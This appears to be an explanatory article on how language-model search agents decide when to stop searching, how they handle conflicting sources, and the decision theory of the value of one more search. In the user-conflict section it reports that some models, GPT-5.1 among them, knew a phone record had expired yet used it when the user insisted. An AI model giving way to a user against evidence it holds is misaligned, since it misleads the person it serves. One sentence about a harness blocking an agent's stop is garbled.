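# When language agents keep searching after finding conflicting evidence

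## How a search agent decides when to stop

A search agent is a language model that looks things up over several rounds before answering a question. In each round, it writes a query, reads what the search engine returns, and either writes another query or gives its answer. "Deep research" products work this way, as do many coding and customer-support assistants, which search a code repository or a company's files instead of the web.

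Retrieval-augmented generation, an older design, searches once and answers from the results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer agents as decision-makers that determine when, where and how to search. These agents must also decide when to stop, which is hardest when the sources contradict each other.

### One run, step by step

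Suppose an agent is asked "Who is the mother of the screenwriter of WarGames?", a question from MuSiQue, a test set whose questions each require a chain of several facts. The agent answers in the format that *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training such agents.

The model first writes out its reasoning that it needs to find the film's screenwriters and then their parents. It then writes a query, say "WarGames screenwriter", between two special markers. When the program around the model, called the harness, detects these markers, it pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the top passages into the text. The model then continues writing. The passages name Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, so the model next searches for Lasker's family. A new passage describes him as the son of the actress Jane Greer and the producer Edward Lasker. The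 model writes "Jane Greer" between answer markers, and the harness ends the run. The full record of reasoning, queries, results and answer is the trajectory. The number of searches in it, here two, is the search depth.

Real runs can go worse. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) includes a log of GPT-4o-mini attempting this question with a harness that alternates sentences of reasoning with retrieval. The harness retrieved the passage about Jane Greer in the second round, but the run continued to the tenth. By then, the model was discussing the screenwriters without mentioning their mothers, and its final answer was wrong.

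A little notation makes it easier to say what happened there. The version here follows *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that meet misleading documents. Let $H_t$ be the history after $t$ searches: the question, all the queries so far and all the text they returned. A policy $\pi$ reads the history and picks the next action $u_t$, which is either a query or "stop":

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \{\text{queries}\} \cup \{\text{stop}\}$$

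After a query, the search engine returns a result $x_{t+1}$, and the new history is $H_{t+1} = (H_t, u_t, x_{t+1})$. The stopping time $\tau$ is the number of searches the agent has made when the search ends. It varies from run to run with what the searches turn up, but it can depend only on results the agent has already seen. If the harness allows at most $B$ searches, then $0 \le \tau \le B$. An answer rule $\rho$ then turns the final history into an answer:

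$$\hat{a} \sim \rho(\cdot \mid H_\tau)$$

The policy $\pi$ determines when the agent stops, and the answer rule $\rho$ determines what it answers. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. In the failed WarGames run, the history contained the right answer after two rounds, but the policy continued the search, and the answer rule then missed a fact that the search had already found. The opposite failure is also possible, since no answer rule can recover a fact that $H_\tau$ does not contain.

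Most agents use one model, in a single stream of text, both to decide when to stop and to give the answer, so a wrong answer alone does not show which job failed. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave the two jobs to separate models. They trained one model to read a conversation between a simulated doctor and a patient, write out its reasoning, and then choose to "continue" or "terminate". When it terminates, a second model reads the conversation up to that point and names the disease. The first model can improve the diagnosis only by choosing a better moment to stop.

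### Four ways a search can end

In the simplest case, the model itself ends the search by answering. In Search-R1, it writes answer markers. In ReAct, a widely copied harness that alternates reasoning with explicit actions, it calls the "Finish" action.

A search can also end because its budget runs out. The Search-R1 loop counts the model's actions and exits at a fixed maximum, whether or not the model has produced an answer. How often this happens depends on the model. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) recorded why each run ended under a limit of eight rounds. An agent using the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 hit the limit on 78 to 88% of questions, depending on the test set, while one using the 7-billion-parameter version did so on at most 0.5%. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that know their limit tend to stop when they reach it rather than in response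 to the evidence, so telling an agent its budget is not enough to make it stop sensibly.

Some systems compute a number from the agent's history and stop when it crosses a threshold. The number might estimate how much of the relevant material the agent has found. *SeekerGym* (2026) obtained a usable stopping signal from models' own estimates of completeness. The raw estimates were imperfect and needed a statistical calibration step, which turns each estimate into an interval with a guaranteed error rate.

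Finally, the harness can force an answer from a model that would have kept searching. Kausik and colleagues built a gate that tracks how closely each query repeats the wording of recent ones and what share of the returned passages is new. If the queries stay repetitive and few passages are new for several rounds in a row, the harness ends the search and makes the model answer. The gate combines a threshold, which triggers the stop, with a forced ending, which gives the model no choice. The two often go together. HALT also forces an ending, but it uses a second model to check after each round whether the retrieved text supports every fact the question depends on, and ends the search once it does.

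Harnesses can prevent endings as well. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026)

An outer program blocked the agent's attempt to stop because the agent's best candidate was within noise of the baseline, and required more work before the run could end.

Interpreting search depth requires knowing why the search ended. If an agent stops after eight searches because it hit an eight-search limit, the count is little evidence of how long the model would have continued.

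### Stopping too early and searching too long

Premature stopping means ending the search when the history does not yet support an answer and further searching could still have helped. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this. GPT-4.1-mini rated the evidence in each round of 28,493 trajectories, and evidence counted as good if it was both clear and sufficient. The rate of runs that ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence was 63.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search training and 35.3% for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

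These figures probably overstate the problem, because for some questions no amount of searching would have produced good evidence. HALT gives an idea of how often more searching would have helped. On 511 questions from the HotpotQA test set, the 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before its evidence covered every required fact. When Roh and Han made it continue, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Even with the whole budget, only 57% of the runs reached full coverage.

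Larger models stop early too, at least in some settings. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, at high reasoning effort, as a shopper in simulated online stores that listed the seller's preferred products first. In all 50 attempts, the agent stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product that was not the best one. Without this steering, it found the best product 90% of the time. Although shopping differs from question answering, the stopping problem is much the same, because the agent ended its search at the first acceptable candidate.

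The opposite error is over-searching, which means continuing to search after further results stop improving the outcome. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had handled correctly and removed its searches one by one, starting with the last, to find the fewest that still gave a correct result. On average, six models made 70.5% more searches than this minimum, although the absolute excess was small (0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough). Xie and colleagues also found that raising the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches reduced its success rate at declining questions that have no answer from 52.3% to 46.3%.

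A drawback of this way of counting is that if an agent finds the right answer, checks it against a second source and keeps it, the check counts as waste. Only someone who already knows the answer can tell what the minimum was.

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a related pair of definitions for single steps rather than whole runs. A search is unnecessary if the model could have answered that sub-question from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, and missing if the model relied on that knowledge and got the fact wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, 27.7% of the search steps were unnecessary, and 34% of the steps without a search contained an error. Because the agent has both faults, simply making it search more or less would reduce one fault and worsen the other.

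### How training produces the policy

Developers usually train search agents in up to two stages. In the first, imitation, they collect good trajectories and train the model to reproduce them. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of the ones that did well. CaRT used both stages in one version of its medical experiment.

A common method for the second stage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question $G$ times, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

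$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct attempt has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and the others have about −0.58. If all four fail, their rewards are the same, so the model has no difference to learn from.

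Search-R1 is the standard recipe for the reinforcement-learning stage. Jin and colleagues skipped imitation and started directly from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The model's only guidance on stopping is an instruction in the prompt that it can search as many times as it wants and can answer once it needs no further outside knowledge. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Training updates the model only on the text it generates, not on the passages it retrieves.

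Jin and colleagues used GRPO as a variant. Their default was an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict rewards. Models learned faster with GRPO, but training became unstable in long runs. With PPO, the larger base model averaged 43.1% exact matches over seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for searching once and answering, and it searched more often as training progressed. The reward doesn't depend on the evidence, so a lucky guess after one search gets the same reward as a carefully checked answer.

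### Why a contradiction is a special case

In the WarGames run, the agent searched a second time because its first search had not identified the mother. An agent that finds contradictory evidence lacks this reason to continue, because it already has an answer it could give.

One task in DRNOISE asks which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certification entries and arrival records together point to Brindle Components, though no single record is enough to identify it. A short trade-press review names Orison Fabrication outright. An agent that has read the review and a few of the records could answer Orison, but it has a reason to doubt that answer. A single late delivery is enough to rule Orison out, while establishing that Brindle is right takes more work because the agent must also check the other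 suppliers.

Stopping rules that look for gaps can miss doubt caused by conflicting evidence. HALT labels each required fact as matched, partly matched or unmatched, and keeps the best label the fact has received from any passage. It has no label for a contradicted fact, so a fact stays matched even if a later page refutes it. Kausik and colleagues' gate measures repetition and novelty, neither of which depends on whether the passages agree.

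A simple model in DRNOISE shows how much damage stopping can do by itself. Suppose that refuting the false answer takes $m$ more searches, that every one of them makes progress, and that before each one the agent stops with probability $s$. If it stops early, it gives the false answer. The probability of that is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 3$, this comes to 49%, even though the agent in the model always answers correctly when the false page is absent or once it has found the refutation. The model is artificial, and real agents also mishandle refutations they have already found. But it explains why a larger search budget may not help, since the agent stopped with searches left.

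## What counts as conflicting evidence

Two pages can give different answers to the same question without contradicting each other. One page may be older than the other or describe a different person with the same name, or the question may have two correct answers. These cases need different checks, and only some need another search.

### A definition and five hard cases

Two pieces of evidence conflict if they cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. To apply this definition, it helps to split a claim into parts:

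$$c = (e, a, t, s, v)$$

A claim assigns a value to an attribute of an entity at a particular time and within a particular scope, meaning the boundaries and conditions under which the claim holds. Two claims conflict when they have the same entity, attribute, time and scope, but their values cannot both be right. If any of those four differs, both claims can be right.

A town's populations in the 2010 and 2020 censuses do not conflict, because they are for different dates. But many pages leave the date out. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched for the number of countries that have recognized same-sex marriage and found pages giving 35, 37 and 38. Each figure may have been correct when its author wrote it, even though they cannot all be correct today.

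A page that lists a population of "about 13,000" agrees with one that lists 13,150, because the rounded figure covers a range that includes 13,150. Two exact counts for the same day conflict even if they differ by one person, although an agent that needs only a rough population can ignore the difference.

Two people with the same name differ in $e$, but the agent may not know that there are two. If one page gives 1951 as the birth year of a chemist named Maria Silva and another gives 1963, either a date is wrong or there are two chemists. The agent needs another detail, such as an employer, to tell which.

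A forecast that a bridge will open in 2025 and a report that it opened in 2026 can both be accurate, because the forecast records what was expected. They conflict only if the agent treats the forecast as evidence of what happened.

The last case shows that a conflict can depend on more than two claims taken together. Suppose a review says a supplier delivered everything on time in March, a contract sets a deadline of 12 March for one shipment, and a warehouse log records its arrival on 14 March. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. An agent that compares pages two at a time will miss this conflict. The false pages in *DRNOISE* are hard to refute for much the same reason, because the counterevidence is spread over individual records.

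### Noise, gaps and ambiguous questions

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for question answering over company documents, tests factual conflicts separately from noisy retrieval and knowledge gaps. Noisy retrieval returns documents that are on a similar topic but irrelevant, while a knowledge gap means that related documents do not contain enough evidence for an answer.

Irrelevant pages can look like conflicting evidence. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "Where do peaches come from?", some results traced the fruit to China, while the writer of another said their favorite peaches came from a farm in Placerville, California. The California page answers a different question, so the agent can discard it without checking anything.

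A knowledge gap leaves nothing to reconcile, so the obvious response is to search again and, if that keeps failing, to decline to answer. Models can be poor at recognizing gaps. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 736 questions, 128 of which the supplied documents could not answer. They scored refusals with a measure that combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. A perfect score is 1, and no model scored above 0.429 without extra training. All four models are small or old by 2026 standards.

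Sources sometimes seem to conflict because the question is ambiguous. "Who has the biggest airport?" has one answer by land area (King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia) and another by passenger numbers (Atlanta). The pages differ in the attribute $a$, so the agent can give both answers or ask which one the user meant.

### Disagreement with the model's own memory

A page can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge. Researchers often study this separately from conflicts between documents, and Mishra and colleagues explicitly leave it out. The definition above covers both, but the agent's options differ. The agent can usually inspect a page's date and author, and perhaps its links to sources, but a remembered fact has none of these and may be out of date. The agent therefore has good reason to look for a second, independent page when a single page contradicts its memory, whereas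 if two pages conflict, it can often start by comparing them.

Conflicts between a retrieved passage and the model's memory are also harder for a harness to catch, because only the passage appears in the search history. A program that compares retrieved passages with each other would miss them.

An agent can also miss a conflict because its retrieval system doesn't return the conflicting evidence. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether retrieval systems still find the claims a document collection supports when those claims conflict with parametric knowledge.

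### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues sorted the search results for 458 questions into five types. Two annotators labeled each set of results independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the agreed labels.

The pages for 161 questions had *no conflict*. They gave equivalent answers, though the level of detail could differ, as with "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" for the Titanic's departure. The pages for 115 questions offered *complementary information*, meaning different answers that are all correct. For example, whether public transportation is faster than driving depends on the city.

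Another 115 questions produced *conflicting opinions or research outcomes*. For example, when the question was whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, one retrieved page called it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes and another advised people with diabetes against it. The annotators distinguished this type from complementary information by asking whether one person could plausibly agree with all the pages.

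*Outdated information* accounted for 62 questions, including the one about same-sex marriage. The remaining 5 involved *misinformation*, which covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate falsehoods. One page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*. According to another page, the season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the error looks like a mix-up of the two dates.

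Cattan and colleagues count complementary information as a conflict, which puts the share of questions with conflicts at 65%. The stricter definition excludes it, which lowers the share to 40%. They chose questions that were likely to produce disagreement, so neither figure shows how common conflicts are in general. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea, reporting that up to 25% of unambiguous questions led to conflicting search results.

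### Conflicts that involve the user

An agent acting for a user must also handle conflicts between what the user says and other evidence. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with a simulated user, giving each model tools to look up records and act on them. Human screening reduced more than 1,000 generated candidate tasks to 238, each with one planted conflict.

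There are three types of conflict. In a *world knowledge conflict* (71 tasks), the user asserts something false, and the agent should correct it before using a tool. In an *input inconsistency* (93 tasks), a shop's customer gives an email address that matches the records but a name that does not, and the agent should clarify the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. In a *multi-source conflict* (74 tasks), a personal assistant has an expired and a current record for the same contact, and the user asks for the expired one. To pass a task, the agent had to detect the conflict explicitly and never expose or alter protected data. A language model judged each run, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

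No model did well on all three types. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on the personal assistant tasks (80%) and the lowest on false statements by the user (7%). MiniMax-M3 led on false statements with 68% but scored 38% on mismatched identities, where Claude Haiku 4.5 led with 73%. Each model had only one attempt per task, and the strongest models of 2026 were not among the nine tested. Still, differences this large within a single model suggest that handling conflicts takes more than one skill.

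Making more tool calls did not reliably help. On the mismatched identities, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.0 tool calls in sequence, compared with 2.28 for MiniMax-M3, which was much less successful. The models differ in other ways, so this does not show that extra calls do harm. Extra calls might not help because another lookup would return the same record, and only the customer can explain the wrong name.

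Some agents gave way to the user even when they had the right information. In one task, the database listed a valid phone number and another marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, worked out that the second number had expired but used it when the user insisted. In another task, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi based on its country of origin, which they believed was Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea, and Lyu and colleagues counted this as a failure because sushi comes from Japan. This example is weaker than it looks because "country of origin" in customs law usually means where the goods were made, so sushi made in Korea would be Korean. The user's claim and the supposed correction may therefore rely on different meanings of the phrase.

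### Detecting a conflict and naming its kind

An agent can choose a suitable check only if it notices the conflict. Current models detect conflicts well when someone points them at the right claim. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a claim and one document at a time, and asked whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. It counted a conflict if at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. Over 2,293 examples, the model found 90% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm in about 2% of the cases without one. Of the 50 errors the team inspected, 28 were faults in the reference labels.

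A search agent has a harder job because nobody tells it which claim to check. Checking documents one at a time also cannot reveal a contradiction that appears only when several records are combined, as with the late shipment.

Models do worse when they have to write an answer. The same team gave three models 100 contentious questions along with pages on both sides. The share of claims in the answers that had pages both for and against them ranged from 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 54% for Qwen3-32B. Instructions to be balanced barely changed this. An answer to a contentious question will contain disputed claims, but hedging earns credit because a claim that acknowledges both sides is scored as supported by both.

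Models have similar trouble with long documents. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) planted contradictory facts in long texts, and the models they tested almost always picked one answer without signaling any doubt.

The problem also occurs in a commercial product. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own correctness check. In 32 of them, the assistant ignored a conflict among the pages it had retrieved, and in 22 it acknowledged one. These counts exclude 112 answers that had already failed a more basic citation test, so the true number of missed conflicts could be higher.

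Models find it harder to

 identify the type of conflict than to notice that one exists. Given the five types with definitions and examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one for 65% of the questions in Cattan and colleagues' set, and GPT-4o for 59%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Giving models the correct type raised the share of responses that suited the conflict by an average of 24 percentage points, so they could often handle a conflict once its type was provided.

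### Which check fits which conflict

Cattan and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how often a search could settle a disagreement. Their annotators found some disagreement in 297 of the 458 questions. Only 67 of these had a single correct answer that some pages got wrong because they were outdated or inaccurate. In the other 230, either several answers were correct or the sources really disagreed.

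| Disagreement | What would settle it | Is another search useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from different dates | The date each figure refers to | Only if the dates are missing or all the figures are old |
| Different people, or different senses of a term | Identifying details, often in the full text | Usually not, if the pages found so far have them |
| Two sources on a plain fact, one of them wrong | A more primary source | Yes |
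| A direct claim against scattered records | The remaining records | Yes, if aimed at those records |
| A page against the model's memory | An independent, dated source | Yes |
| The user's details against a database | A question to the user | No |
| A preference that depends on unstated circumstances | A question to the user | No |
| Differing values or opinions | Nothing | Only to find out what the main positions are |

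When a conflict comes from outdated information, comparing dates is often enough to resolve it, and search results frequently include them. But the relevant date is the one the figure refers to. An article from 2026 can repeat a count from 2021, so an agent that trusts the newest page could pick the older number.

Reading a page in full can also help more than searching again. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's excerpts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. Another search would probably have returned more excerpts with the same problem.

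When one source is wrong, further searching is worthwhile only if it finds new evidence. Many pages repeat another page's claim without evidence of their own. In 85 of the 256 Yuanbao answers, Zhao and colleagues found that the assistant cited several pages whose support for the main claim did not come from independent sources. An agent that settles a conflict by counting pages can therefore be misled by a single error that many sites have copied. It would do better to look for the original record or announcement.

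Cattan and colleagues' category of opinions and research outcomes is too broad to determine which check an agent should run. Their examples include whether humans are fundamentally good, which no search will settle, and whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, where a review that pools many trials could reasonably change the answer. An agent should look for such a review before it concludes that the experts disagree.

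Some disagreements cannot be settled from any document, because the missing fact is about the user. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 cases in which an assistant's stored notes about a person conflict even though they may all be true. In one case, the assistant has to find the quickest way to reach a man called Greg, who takes updates in person in one work setting and by detailed text message in another. The question leaves out which setting he is in now.

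Simple rules are not enough. Following the majority of the notes produced a tie in 28% of the cases where a preference depended on context, and the margin was at most one note in 72% of them. A program that looked for opposing words in the notes recognized only 18% of the conflicts.

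## What one more search is worth

Even when another search could settle a disagreement, it takes time and money and may not change the answer. Decision theory weighs these against the value of information, which is how much an observation is expected to improve a decision before the time and money it takes are subtracted.

The theory dates from the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for a sample before committing to a choice. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), contrasted this approach with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, Howard noted, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure, although a decision-maker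 also needs to know what depends on the news.

### The formulas

Suppose an agent has to choose an answer $a$, and its quality depends on a fact $\omega$ that the agent does not know. The agent's belief $b(\omega)$ gives each possible fact a probability, and the utility $U(a, \omega)$ is how good the answer is if $\omega$ is true. The best the agent can expect from answering now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\omega b(\omega)\, U(a, \omega)$$

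If someone could reveal $\omega$ first, the agent would always choose the best answer for it. The expected gain is the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_\omega b(\omega) \max_a U(a, \omega) - V(b)$$

A real search returns a result $x$ that may be wrong or incomplete. The agent revises its belief to $b_x$ and then chooses the best answer. Averaging over the possible results gives the expected value of sample information:

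$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_x p(x)\, V(b_x) - V(b)$$

An agent looking one search ahead should search only if the EVSI exceeds the cost $c$ of the search, with both measured in the same unit. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) give the example of a document that costs £5 of an analyst's time to read, when finding a relevant one would avoid £200 in litigation costs.

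No search can be worth more than perfect information, so if the EVPI is at most $c$, the agent can stop without working out what a search might return.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to say whether a museum opens on Mondays. Before searching, it assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Its sources are independent, and each is right 80% of the time. The agent scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

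If it answers immediately, it can expect 0.5. One source would raise this to 0.8, so the first search is worth 0.3.

Suppose the first source says the museum is open. The agent now believes this with probability 0.8. A second source will agree with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which would raise the belief to about 0.94. With probability 0.32 it will disagree, which would lower the belief to 0.5. The expected score after a second source is

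$$0.68 \times \frac{0.64}{0.68} + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

The second source is worth nothing because it doesn't raise the 0.8 that the agent can already expect. If it agrees, the agent gives the same answer with more confidence. If it disagrees, the two answers are tied and the agent gains nothing by switching.

If the agent reads the second source anyway and the two sources disagree, the agent's belief returns to 0.5. A third source would break the tie, so it is worth 0.3.

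| Sources read | Belief that the museum is open | EVPI | Value of one more source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One says open | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two say open | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| One says open, one says closed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Evidence is valuable only if it can change a decision, which is why conflict between sources can justify another search when agreement does not. But an estimate that looks only one search ahead can put the value of searching at zero even when two more sources together could outvote the first.

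The value of another search also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2, and declining to answer scores 0. With a belief of 0.8, answering has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the agent checks a second source, agreement makes answering safer, and disagreement leads the agent to decline. Checking raises the expected score to 0.56, so the option to decline makes a source that was worth nothing before worth 0.16.

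A fact can greatly affect the outcome without changing which decision is best. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built planning tasks in which a person holds facts missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about that price cannot improve the plan. Correcting the price of maltose, however, changes the best blend.

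Agents are not good at distinguishing facts that change the best plan from similar-sounding facts that do not. Tang and colleagues tested four models on 43 tasks, and the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the first kind and 32 to 41% of the second. The test measures a fact's importance by the worst loss from not knowing it, rather than by an expected value. On either measure, a fact that cannot change the plan scores zero.

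### When the third page is an echo

The value of 0.3 assumes that the third source is independent, meaning that, whatever the true answer is, an error in one source doesn't make an error in another more likely. Independent sources still often agree, because they tend to be right.

A page that merely repeats another page's claim is an echo. Suppose the first page says the museum is open, the second says it is closed, and the third is an echo of the first with probability $q$. If it is an echo, it says "open" whatever the truth is, and the agent's chance of being right stays at 0.5. If it is independent, following it gives a chance of 0.8. The value of the third page is therefore

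$$0.5q + 0.8(1 - q) - 0.5 = 0.3(1 - q)$$

At $q = 0.5$, the value is 0.15. If a search costs 0.1, it is worth making only when $q$ is below two thirds.

The agent should weigh the two possible results differently. If the third page lists the museum as closed, it cannot be a copy of the first, so it counts in full and the agent should be 80% sure that the museum is closed. If the page lists the museum as open and $q$ is 0.5, the agent should be only 60% sure that it is open.

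Mistaking an echo for an independent source can also make the agent stop searching when it should continue. Suppose the third page says "open" but is an echo. If the agent counts pages, it finds two against one, believes "open" with probability 0.8, and concludes that another source is worth nothing. If it recognizes the echo, the count is one against one and another independent source is worth 0.3. With eight echoes instead of one, an agent that counts pages would put the odds on "open" at 65,536 to 1, although the independent sources would still be tied.

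Two practical definitions help identify echoes. Zhao and colleagues instruct their judging model to trace each page's support for the main claim to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. Two newspapers that republish one press release share a root, but two reporters who interviewed different people do not. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a graph in which each record links to the records it came from. Two claims are independent if each has at least one acceptable original source and they share none. This definition is strict, because two pages that share one source can still add some separate evidence.

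For such partial overlap, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a discount proposed by Wu (2026). If $m$ pages share an origin and $\rho$ is the strength of their dependence, from 0 to 1, they count as roughly

$$\frac{m}{1 + \rho(m - 1)}$$

independent pages. Eight pages with $\rho = 0.5$ count as about 1.8, and no number of such pages counts as more than 2. The formula is an approximation, and it leaves the agent with the hard part, which is estimating $\rho$.

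The model may also have learned a fact from the same website that the search engine returns. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched answers the models already found plausible. A page that agrees with the model's memory may therefore be weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Whether models count copies as confirmation

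*Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that deep research agents take paraphrased copies of a false claim for independent support, according to *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a "provenance gate", which treats pages with the same underlying structure as one source. But when Yang, Zeng and Li tested the gate on copies without a common template, it did not help an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B.

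Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, isolated the effect of copying by using claims about invented people, about whom the models could know only what they read in news reports. Each model judged 80 false claims as true or false after reading one or more reports from invented outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

| Share of false claims accepted | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
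|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Identical copies of a report made Llama 3.2 and phi4 more likely to accept a claim, and telling the models that the copies came from one source made no significant difference. Acceptance did not rise significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, which left little room for an increase.

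Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably overreacted to the note. Three copies of a report contain no more evidence than the original, so the note should have returned the acceptance rate to about 64%, but the rate fell to 0%. The model may have read the note as a hint that the claim was false. Its behavior made more sense when it could answer "unsure", which it did for 89% of the claims after a single report and for all of them after copies with the note.

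All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and they judged reports they were given instead of searching. The experiment therefore shows how models can misread copies, but not how often a current agent would.

Copies are common in the news. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a lower bound because their sample left out most of the collection, including the matching copies of many sampled articles. The figure also doesn't estimate $q$, which depends on what the search engine returns for a particular question.

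Comparing the wording of pages can miss those that repeat the same source in different words. The same detector recognized 92% of reprints with light edits but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar problem when agents shared what they had read. Rules meant to require independent sources rejected every verbatim copy but accepted roughly two thirds of false claims backed by a reworded copy.

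### When free evidence can do harm

Would a search ever make the agent worse off if it cost nothing? I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), proved that it would not, at least in expectation:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, V(b_x) \ge V(b)$$

Free evidence has positive expected value if some possible result would make another answer strictly better than $a^*$, the best answer before the search. Otherwise, its expected value is zero. The agent could ignore the result and give $a^*$ anyway, which on average would be exactly as good as giving it now, because the agent's revised beliefs average out to its current beliefs. Any gain comes from the agent's ability to choose a better answer when the result points to one.

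According to the theorem, an agent judging by its own current probabilities should not expect another search to leave it worse off. A particular search can still do harm, because a misleading page can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The theorem also depends on several premises, and a language agent can violate each of them.

The argument for one more search assumes that searching uses no resources and that the agent can still give any answer afterward. Neither assumption holds if searches use up a limited budget. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) gave Nemotron, an open-weight model, a decisive passage in its context, but in 19 of 51 runs the model still exhausted its search budget and returned no answer.

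The agent must also revise its belief by as much as the evidence warrants, then choose the answer it now considers most likely. Suppose the museum sources are tied, the agent leans toward the first one, and it gives up that answer with probability $r$ when the third source contradicts it. The third source is then worth $0.3r$ instead of 0.3. An agent that never changes its mind gains nothing from the search but still spends time and compute on it.

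Ganguly found that this can happen even when the model has been given the right answer. Ganguly took questions that models had answered wrongly without searching, replayed the wrong answers in the conversation, and supplied passages that contained the right ones. A confident earlier answer reduced Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. But gpt-oss abstained more often than it repeated the mistake, so the pressure did not simply make it agree.

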